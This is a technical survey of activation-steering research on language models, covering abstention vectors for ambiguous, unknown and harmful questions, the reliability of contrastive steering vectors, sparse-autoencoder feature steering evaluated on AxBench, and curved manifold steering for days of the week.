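A good edit would raise the abstention rate without raising the over-abstention rate. In the middle layers, adding the matched vectors raised the abstention rate for ambiguous and unknown questions. It couldn't raise the rate for harmful requests, because the unedited model already declined all of them. It also raised the over-abstention rate in all three categories. Subtracting the vectors lowered the abstention rate.

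The vectors therefore seem to control how readily the model declines, with little sign that they help it tell which questions to decline. This would be expected, since adding the same vector to every activation moves answerable questions towards abstention too. Itai and colleagues describe a related study by Joad and colleagues, who found that directions for many kinds of refusal all led to a similar trade-off between refusing more of what a model should refuse and refusing too many other requests.

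In one example, the model's original answer confidently dated a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance to 1940, although the question didn't identify the bill. After Itai and colleagues added the vector for ambiguity, the model's reasoning mentioned that there were several bills, and its reply was a question about which one the user meant. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect on either rate. The judge checked only for abstention, so the rates don't measure whether steering made the remaining answers less accurate or less fluent.

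### Did matching the prompts help?

Vectors from matched prompts had larger effects than those from unmatched ones for all three reasons for declining, whether the vectors were added or subtracted, and whether or not the model reasoned before answering. When Itai and colleagues compared strengths up to 16, they tested each vector at its own best layer, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

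Scaling the vectors to length 1 probably explains some of the difference between matched and unmatched prompts. Suppose an unmatched vector is c + q, where c is the effect of ambiguity and q is an unrelated difference of the same length at right angles to c. After scaling, a step of 16 along this vector moves the activation only 11.3 along c, and equally far along q. A larger step could make up the lost distance along c, but would also move the activation further along q. The result is therefore good evidence that matched prompts have more effect for the same size of step, but weaker evidence that unmatched prompts couldn't reach the same effect with a larger one.

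The test may also have favoured the matched vectors, because its questions came from the same procedure as the matched pairs. Many of the clear questions in those pairs contain a year or another detail that their ambiguous partners lack. The matched vector for ambiguity may partly represent the absence of such details, which are also missing from the ambiguous test questions. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested other kinds of question. Held-out questions from the original collections would favour the unmatched vectors, so better results from the matched vectors on those questions would be more convincing.

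For ambiguous questions, the matched vector had a larger effect than the unmatched one, even though both unmatched sets came from AmbigQA and so didn't differ in source style the way AdvBench and Alpaca do. With only 64 questions on each side, the unmatched sets can still differ by chance in subject and wording, and matching removes most of those differences.

### Effects on the other kinds of question

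A vector made for one kind of question often affected abstention on another. The vectors for unknown and harmful questions each changed the abstention rates for both of the other kinds, while the vector for ambiguity changed only the rate for unknown questions. In one example, the model had declined to say who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, but it named an author after Itai and colleagues subtracted the vector for ambiguity.

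The vectors overlap slightly, but more than random directions in this model, which typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. At the layers where each vector worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between unknown and harmful, 0.16 between ambiguous and unknown, and 0.09 between ambiguous and harmful. A step of 16 along the vector for unknown questions therefore moves the activation about 3 along the vector for harmful requests, and Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from small steps along the matched vectors.

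They consider the low cosine between the vectors for ambiguous questions and harmful requests consistent with the ambiguity vector having no effect on harmful requests. But cosine is symmetric, so it can't explain why the vector for harmful requests did affect ambiguous questions. The model's behavior before steering may explain the difference. The model declined every harmful request, perhaps by a wide margin, in which case a small steering effect wouldn't change the outcome. Ambiguous questions may be closer to the point where the model switches between answering and declining.

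Because of this overlap, an edit that makes a model less hesitant about unfamiliar questions could also make it less careful with harmful ones. An edit aimed at either behavior therefore needs testing on both kinds of question.

### Broken text in the early layers

Edits in the early layers often made more than 10% of the responses break down, for example into endless repetition, and Itai and colleagues excluded those layers from their analysis. They used steps of the same length at every layer, but activations in language models usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a step of 16 was probably much larger relative to the early activations. The early layers may also not represent the concept. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in Llama 2 began to separate by behaviour, and not just by answer letter, about a third of the way through the model.

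A strength of 32 caused the same kind of breakdown in some other settings, so the main results use 16. Strengths are not directly comparable across models. The unscaled difference vectors in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were only about a tenth as long as those in Qwen3-4B, and Itai and colleagues tested the Llama model at strengths from 0.25 to 8.

### Cleaning up unmatched data

Matched prompts aren't always available. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) steered for truthfulness by comparing true and false answers to the same questions, but for sentiment they had to use unrelated positive and negative sentences. Two other 2026 studies try to remove the unwanted differences between unmatched prompts after collecting the data.

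*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) includes a test of how topic imbalance affects steering vectors. The researchers sorted prompts into five groups by topic and made two datasets of equal size for each of ten concepts. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. They scored the resulting vectors on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models towards chosen concepts.

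An ordinary average-based vector scored 0.565 on the balanced data but 0.306 on the skewed data. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic. Projecting out the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The researchers' own method doesn't need topic labels. It uses how activations vary among examples labelled by concept to determine what to filter out. It scored 0.543, 88% of its score on balanced data, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

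This is encouraging, but the test suits the method. The researchers defined the topics by grouping the model's own activations, so each topic probably corresponds to a clear direction that a projection can remove. Differences in length, tone and format between two real collections may not correspond to such clear directions.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, matched activations instead of prompts. They contrasted answers to biomedical questions from PubMedQA with answers to the general instructions in Alpaca. For each token's activation in the medical answers, they found the most similar activation in a batch of general ones and subtracted it. If the two tokens are alike, the subtraction should cancel what they share and leave the difference in context.

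This method can use some general activations several times and others not at all, so it changes the balance of the general set as well as the pairing. Hiramatsu and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. They used language models to interpret the features by steering with them, and kept two to four features for each model and layer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the features the researchers kept at one layer represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The ordinary difference vector mixed these subjects. Depending on the prompt, it made the model write about immune signalling, mouse models or even the fuel cars use in heavy traffic. To measure consistency, the researchers had a language model name the main concept steering had added to each of 128 responses, then calculated how similar those names were. Across two models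 and two layers in each, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for the selected features.

Hiramatsu and colleagues put randomly chosen differences through the same filter and found that some of that gain came from selection. Narrow concepts also score higher on the measure. A vector that always adds diseases will score better than one that adds whatever kind of medical content fits the prompt, even if the user wants the second. The method is most useful for separating the parts of a mixed vector, and is less clearly an improvement when the mixture was the target.

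### When matched pairs still give an unreliable vector

Matching keeps unwanted differences out of the vector, but the vector may still fail on a new question. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's personality and behaviour, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. It measured how far the vector moved the model's preference between the two answers to each question. The effects varied widely within every set, and in several sets the vector moved the model's preference away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

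The answer letters were part of the cause, even though Tan and colleagues had assigned them at random so that their effect would cancel out in the average. One vector worked better when the desired answer was B, and another when it was A. Balancing a nuisance variable such as the answer letter removes that variable's own effect from the vector, but the concept's effect can still depend on it.

Multiple-choice questions are also a harder test of a fixed vector than they seem. Suppose the model's preference for A over B were a linear score of the edited activation. Adding the vector would then shift that preference by the same amount on every question. If A and B were the desired answer equally often, the shift would be in the wrong direction on half of the questions. To do better, the later layers have to combine the vector with information from the question about each option. Belrose's argument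 for the difference vector doesn't cover this case, because no single linear score represents the desired answer on every question.

Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but on average less well, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both versions of the prompt. This is inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

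### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun looked for signs of an unreliable vector in the activations used to make it. Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions from the same collection, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of all the test questions, depending on how Braun worded the pairs. For individual sets, the figure ranged from 3% to 50%.

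One predictor was agreement among the pairs, which Braun measured as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, and the average comes out short. If all the differences have about the same length, then

average cosine = length of the vector / length of a typical difference.

In the most steerable sets, the difference for a typical pair was about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. Even in these sets, the vector was therefore only a rough fit, at an angle of about 60 degrees to a typical difference. In the least steerable sets, a typical difference was more than four times as long as the vector, so the average cosine was below 0.25.

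Researchers have a reason to keep the pairs together. Re-pairing the inputs at random changes the individual differences but not the difference vector, so agreement among the individual differences can be informative only if the pairs are properly matched.

The other predictor was how well the two classes separate along the vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2],

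where m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the positive and negative activations along the vector, and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 means that the best cut-off sorts 69% of the activations correctly, and a d′ of 2 means 84%. Sets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Separation is a helpful sign that a steering vector will work, but clear separation isn't required. Itai and colleagues found clear separation in the middle layers for harmful requests and some for unknown questions, but no notable increase in separation there for ambiguous questions. The vector for ambiguity still changed how often the model abstained.

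Collecting more pairs won't necessarily help. In most of Braun's sets, a vector made from 100 pairs already had a cosine above 0.9 with one made from 500, so a vector can be stable and still steer badly. Braun also tried seven formats for the pairs, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a final answer. The resulting vectors had cosines as low as 0.07 with each other, but no format was clearly better, and the sets that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others.

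All seven of Braun's formats used the same question on both sides, so the experiment compared different kinds of matched pair and didn't test unrelated questions. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the advantage that Itai and colleagues found for matched prompts.

Braun's results are correlations in one model, and the test questions came from the same sets as the pairs. For a new kind of prompt, a researcher could write a few matched pairs in the new style and check whether their activation differences point in the same direction as the existing vector. A more direct test would be to steer the new prompts and count how many move the wrong way. If many do, a good average on the original questions is little reason to trust the vector on the new ones.

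## Language models writing about a chosen concept: vectors, probes and selected features

Researchers also steer language models to bring a chosen subject into whatever they write. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, and Claude 3 Sonnet worked the bridge into its answers. This result is weak evidence about how well the millions of other features in the same dictionary work for steering. Later studies tested features on hundreds of concepts, alongside difference vectors, probes and plain prompting.

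### Three ratings and one score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a test that several later studies adopted. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request to explain natural selection, while an edit pushes it towards an unrelated concept. A good answer includes the concept, still deals with the instruction and reads fluently. A judge, OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini, rates each of these qualities 0, 1 or 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

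score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or zero if any rating is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same test, give examples of rated answers. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, is 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China clamped, the model was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended sights in Beijing. This answer got 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so its score is 0, although an ordinary average would be 1.

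This rule stops a method from scoring well by repeating the concept's name or by ignoring the concept and answering normally. It also lets one harsh rating wipe out the score of an otherwise good answer.

### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from labels that language models wrote for sparse autoencoder features, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of them answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and half ordinary answers from the Gemma model. For each activation edit and each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

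They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a passage. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
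| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The difference vector and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference vector's steering score was more than twice the probe's. This agrees with the earlier results on truthfulness. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because Wu and colleagues chose its training settings by how well it detected concepts. The same applies to the vector trained only to steer, which came last even though it learned to make answers containing the concept more likely.

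The positive and negative answers used to make the difference vector were poorly matched. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers and Gemma wrote the negative ones, to different instructions. The vector therefore also contains the average difference between the two models' writing styles, and adding it pushes Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's style as well as towards the concept. Using GPT-4o-mini's answers for the other 499 concepts as the negative set would cancel most of this style difference. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, so 0.239 may underestimate how well a better-matched difference vector would work.

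The difference vector's lead over labelled features was small. It won on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, and nearly all of its advantage came from the earlier layer in each model. In the later layer of the larger model, it scored 0.158 and labelled features scored 0.140.

Prompting scored far higher than both. GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the software placed it before the user's request. Prompting scored about 0.7 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, which follows instructions better. The difference vector scored hardly any higher in the larger model.

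The two feature rows are the most useful for anyone choosing a feature. Wu and colleagues suspected that some labels were wrong, so they also picked the feature whose activations best separated the training examples. This improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

### Adding a feature or clamping it

For the main AxBench results, Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction to the activation, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Wu and colleagues switched to clamping, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

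This is surprising because clamping a feature at c adds (c − f)d, where f is the feature's activation. When f is zero, clamping is the same as ordinary addition, and most concept features should be inactive on an unrelated instruction.

The formula in the study may explain why clamping did poorly. It subtracts the feature's raw weighted sum, taken before the step that sets inactive features to zero. If the raw sum is −50, the edit adds an extra 50 units of the direction even when the clamping value c is close to zero. If the software follows the printed formula, this would also explain why Wu and colleagues found that small clamping values affected the output in much the same way as large ones. Jørgensen and Hansen subtracted the actual activation and got good results from clamping, so the method itself is probably not at fault.

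### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the poor results on the choice of features. They distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately does nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 makes the model write a coherent sentence about hair.

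To find features of the second kind, they compute an output score in three steps:

1. They multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a value for every token, and keep the 20 highest tokens.
2. They amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,".
3. They find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If its probability is p and its rank is r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is (1 − r/V)p, minus the same quantity without the edit.

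The method needs no labelled examples. In a random sample of features from both Gemma models, early layers had mostly input features and the last third of the layers had mostly output features. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features whose output score passed a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
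|---|---|---|
| AxBench, difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| AxBench, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct only relative to AxBench's published score. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered features, the scores improved by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Most of the apparent gain in layer 31 was there before filtering.

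Arad and colleagues' scoring method may explain much of that. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over the test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer first. For example, if one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 and another 0, 2 and 2, both score zero under AxBench's method, but averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2. Their features therefore can't be ranked against AxBench's difference vector.

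Filtering also removes concepts from the test. If the feature for rental services has a low output score, the filter drops that concept instead of finding a better feature for it. The higher average is good evidence that the output score predicts which features will steer well, but it doesn't show that a user who needs a particular concept will get a better result.

### Better matches, simpler concepts or more tuning?

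Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sport. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then scored how well the predictions matched the users' tags, penalizing false positives heavily. After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

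On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in the results Wu and colleagues had reported, though prompting still worked better. The improvement also appeared in a layer and on forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop the method, so it wasn't just a product of their choice of settings. They plot the main scores but don't list the values.

More careful tuning probably explains little of the improvement, because when Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated 100 random features under the original labels, the scores were close to AxBench's. They tried 20 strengths for every feature and used 20 instructions, compared with AxBench's ten. They present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing strengths for each concept.

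Simpler concepts explain part of the improvement. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than the AxBench concept "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Prompting, which doesn't depend on features, also scored higher with the new tags. But the tags closed most of the gap between features and prompting on the concept rating, which easier concepts alone wouldn't necessarily do.

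Feature choice explains some of the rest. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected features the original automatic labels, those features still steered better than random ones. This was true even without the output score, which made only a modest difference.

That seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help, but the procedures differ. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 given concepts, however poor the best match was. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches between forum tags and features and ignore every other tag, and they were choosing from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Their result shows that the dictionary contains features that steer well towards simple topics, but not that it contains one for every topic a user might name.

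They also didn't make difference vectors for the same tags, although the tagged posts would have made this easy. Difference vectors might have improved as much as the features did. When they tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with another set of autoencoders, they couldn't steer the model well.

### Tasks that a simple rule can check

Xie compared single features with difference vectors on formatting tasks, where a program can check the answers. Each contrast pair was the same prompt with and without an instruction such as "use only lower-case letters", so the pairs were much better matched than AxBench's. Xie then removed the instruction and tested whether an edit to Gemma-2-9B-it could have the same effect.

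For answers in JSON, a standard data format, the difference vector succeeded 97.6% of the time. The best of three selected features succeeded 43.9% of the time, which was worse than adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt (67.1%). For lower-case answers, the difference vector succeeded 95.6% of the time and the two selected features 91.1% and 92.2%. These percentages fit a test of 90 answers, which would put the better feature three answers behind the difference vector. All three edits did better than the written instruction, which worked 80% of the time.

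The labels did not predict these results well. All three JSON features had labels related to JSON, yet one never produced a valid answer. The two lower-case features seemed to represent audio and punctuation.

Xie reports that features outperformed difference vectors on mathematics problems. At a constant strength, a feature often made the model repeat one word, so Xie made the strength decay as the model wrote. In Gemma-2-2B, the strength started at 600 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. This kind of edit mostly affects how the answer begins, and Xie found that it worked much like adding a guiding word to the prompt. Getting the model to start reasoning step by step may be enough to improve a mathematics answer, but JSON output has to be valid throughout.

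### A correct label can still mispredict the effect

A label may accurately describe the texts that most strongly activate a feature but not the effect of amplifying or subtracting that feature.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it that is active when the model explains that it is only an AI. They asked the model about its interests while subtracting the feature's direction, with a step about a quarter as long as a typical activation. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as the feature's label would suggest. But the share in which the model spoke as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The vocabulary was as varied as in unsteered answers, so the rise wasn't a sign of the text breaking down.

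How often this happens is unknown. They screened 50 features in another model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found no other clean case, but the edits there usually damaged the text before a new style could appear. They also found that common automatic checks miss such damage. At one setting, a detector for loops and very short answers flagged none of the 96 responses, although only 12 were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

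A feature's effect can also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. The effects varied especially widely for features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A feature that helps the model copy should raise the score of a different word in every prompt, so "copying" could be an accurate label for it even though it doesn't consistently promote any particular word.

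Scattered effects on the next token matter less when the goal is to make the model write about a topic. A baseball feature could make "pitcher" more likely in one sentence and "stadium" more likely in another and still do what the user wanted. Hoang and colleagues also removed features instead of amplifying them, so their results don't directly show how many features would fail AxBench's test.

### What selecting features adds

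Choosing a feature by its label requires no new examples, but on AxBench it worked less well than subtracting averages. It also saves little money, since generating the 144 examples for a concept cost Wu and colleagues about $0.008. Arad and colleagues report that computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would take more than a day. However, each dictionary needs to be scored only once, and scoring a shortlist of candidates takes minutes.

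Selecting features has a clearer advantage when a concept is mixed with something else, because the person choosing can leave out the unwanted part, which a difference vector would include. They need to test each candidate feature's effect on the model's writing, since neither its label nor its ability to detect the concept is enough to choose it by.

Autoencoders often split a concept among several features, so one feature may cover only part of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours to the selection could help.

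Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used an algorithm to select all the features. The aim was to make a model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise measured how often each feature was active in examples of each kind. The algorithm then built a vector from the features that would best shift these frequencies towards the target, excluding any that would shift the frequencies too far from those of ordinary questions. On Gemma-2-9B-it, vectors made from 100 features beat a written instruction for five of the seven kinds of question.

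Morise reports the best of 34 combinations of settings for each kind, which favours steering somewhat. The baseline was another method based on autoencoders, so the study doesn't show whether a plain difference vector from the same examples would have done as well. The method now needs labelled sets of text, just as a difference vector does, and the autoencoder adds a way to filter the difference between those sets.

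### How much rests on the judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote many of the feature labels, all the positive training examples and the steering prompts, and it also graded the answers. Methods trained on its examples learned its way of working a concept into an answer, and it may have graded answers written that way more favorably. Similarly, the model that judged the steered questions in Morise's study had also filtered the examples used to make the vectors.

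The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped a feature for cavalry and asked the model to reword "The chicken is ready to eat". The model's answer included a hungry horse, but the judge gave it a concept rating of 0. With a feature for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish and again got 0. A concept rating of 1 would have raised the horse answer's overall score from 0 to 1, because its other two ratings were both 1.

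Errors like these could change the order of methods with close scores. The difference vector led labelled features by 0.074 on AxBench. That lead would disappear if the judge had wrongly given an extra 7.4% of the feature-steered answers a 0 instead of a 1. Prompting's lead over the difference vector would disappear only if the same kind of error affected about two thirds of the vector's answers, which is implausible.

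Jørgensen and Hansen compared the judge with a small group of Danish students. The students were more generous on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another. Xie's formatting tests need no judge, so they avoid any such bias. The difference vector beat single features there too, by a wide margin for JSON and a negligible one for lower case. A program can't check whether an answer brings in baseball naturally, but people could re-rate a random sample of the answers that scored zero, where a mistaken rating has the largest effect. None of these scores measure side effects on other tasks.

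## Days of the week: moving along a curve instead of a straight line

Steering with a difference vector treats a concept as a straight direction, so half a step should produce half the change. This makes sense for formality, but less so for a concept whose values form a cycle, such as the days of the week. Some language models represent the days as points on a circle, so a straight line from Monday to Thursday misses Tuesday and Wednesday, which lie between them on the circle.

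### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circle by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order in one group, and the months do the same in another. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) also reports a circle for the days of the week in Gemma-2-2b.

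To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". The models solved 31 and 29 of the 49 problems. The researchers numbered the days and assigned day a the point

circle(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).

They then trained a linear probe to predict these two coordinates from the activation at the day's token. To replace Monday with another day, they set the activation so that the probe would predict the new day's coordinates, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole activation from a problem about the new day.

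This edit combines a probe with hand design. Training determined how the circle maps onto the activations, but the researchers chose the circle, the even spacing and the target point.

### Why the straight path misses Tuesday

If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is 51.4° further around, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The difference vector from Monday to Thursday is then (−1.90, 0.43). The table compares adding a fraction of this vector with moving the same fraction of the way along the arc from Monday to Thursday.

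| Fraction of the way | Straight path | Distance from centre | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | Monday |
| 1/3 | (0.37, 0.14) | 0.39 | (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday |
| 1/2 | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.22 | (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| 2/3 | (−0.27, 0.29) | 0.39 | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday |
| 1 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 | Thursday |

The straight path passes close to the centre, far from the activation for any day. If later layers use only the angle, the model would still output Tuesday and Wednesday, but only between about 36% and 64% of the way along the path. If they also use the distance from the centre, the output near the centre is hard to predict.

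The straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday end at the same point. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring* that when the target is one of the seven days, their curved edit is exactly a difference of means. The curve therefore has no advantage for changing Monday to Thursday and matters only for the intermediate steps.

### Fitting the curve and applying the edit

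Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the days of the week to demonstrate steering along a curve, or manifold, in its 2026 post *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) present the full study in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers. They fitted the curve in three steps:

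1. They reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.
2. They averaged the activations of all the questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point per day.
3. They fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, that passes exactly through the seven points.

To steer from one day to another, they took 50 points along the curve. At each point they replaced the 64 components of the activation, left the rest unchanged, and recorded the model's output for 16 questions.

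The researchers chose to group activations by answer and to close the curve. The activations determined where the seven points lay, and so the curve's exact shape. The direction of travel is also a choice. In Goodfire's demonstration, the path from Monday to Friday goes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, although going back through Sunday and Saturday would be a day shorter.

### How much better was the curved path?

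The model's probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, tokens unrelated to the question sometimes received more probability in total than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues plot these probabilities without stating values.

Their numerical score measures how far the steered outputs are from natural ones. They fitted a second curve through the model's average unsteered outputs for each answer, and compared each steered output p with the nearest point q on that curve:

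d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

The sum covers the possible answers plus one category for all other tokens. The distance is zero when the two distributions match. The table gives the total over the 50 points, averaged over pairs of answers.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

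The curved path did 2.6 to 3 times better on every task. But on the weekday task, even the straight path's outputs were on average only about 0.02 from natural ones, so they were probably unnatural for only a short stretch of the path.

The score also combines two kinds of error. An output split equally between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from a confident "Monday", even if unrelated tokens get no probability. A lower score could therefore mean fewer unrelated answers, a better order of days, or both.

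Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs. They started from a straight line and searched for activations that would make the model's output move smoothly from day to day. The path they found was closer to the fitted curve than the straight line was (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). This is good evidence that the curve reflects how the last layers turn activations into answers.

### The two edits replaced different amounts

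The comparison with the straight path is flawed because the two methods replaced different amounts of the activation. For the curved path, the researchers replaced 64 components and kept the rest. For the straight path, they replaced all 4,096 numbers with a weighted average of the two days' mean activations. Some of the difference in scores could come from this mismatch.

When Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) confined both edits to 64 components in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, the curve's advantage almost disappeared. For days of the week, the average distance from natural outputs was 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line. But this near-tie is weak evidence about which path is better, because neither edit worked well. Even at the end of the path, the target day was the most probable token for only 29% of pairs.

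The results for months are more informative, because both edits made the target month the most probable token at the end of every path. The straight line scored slightly better (0.1116 against 0.1152), although a month was the top prediction at only 12.5% of its points, compared with 18% on the curve. Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which may tend to begin its answers with other words. Repeating the test on the original model, with both edits replacing the same components, would show how much the curve itself contributes.

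### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

The fitted curve passes through seven measured points, with a spline interpolating between them. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the interpolated parts correspond to anything in the model. When they moved along the curve at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. A small movement along the curve between days had 3.7 times as much effect on later activations as one at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

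At layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Few layers remain after that one, so a gradual change in the activation becomes a gradual change in the output probabilities. The smoothness therefore isn't evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would place the activation between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large edit along a direction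 for "late" or "early" changed it by more than an hour.

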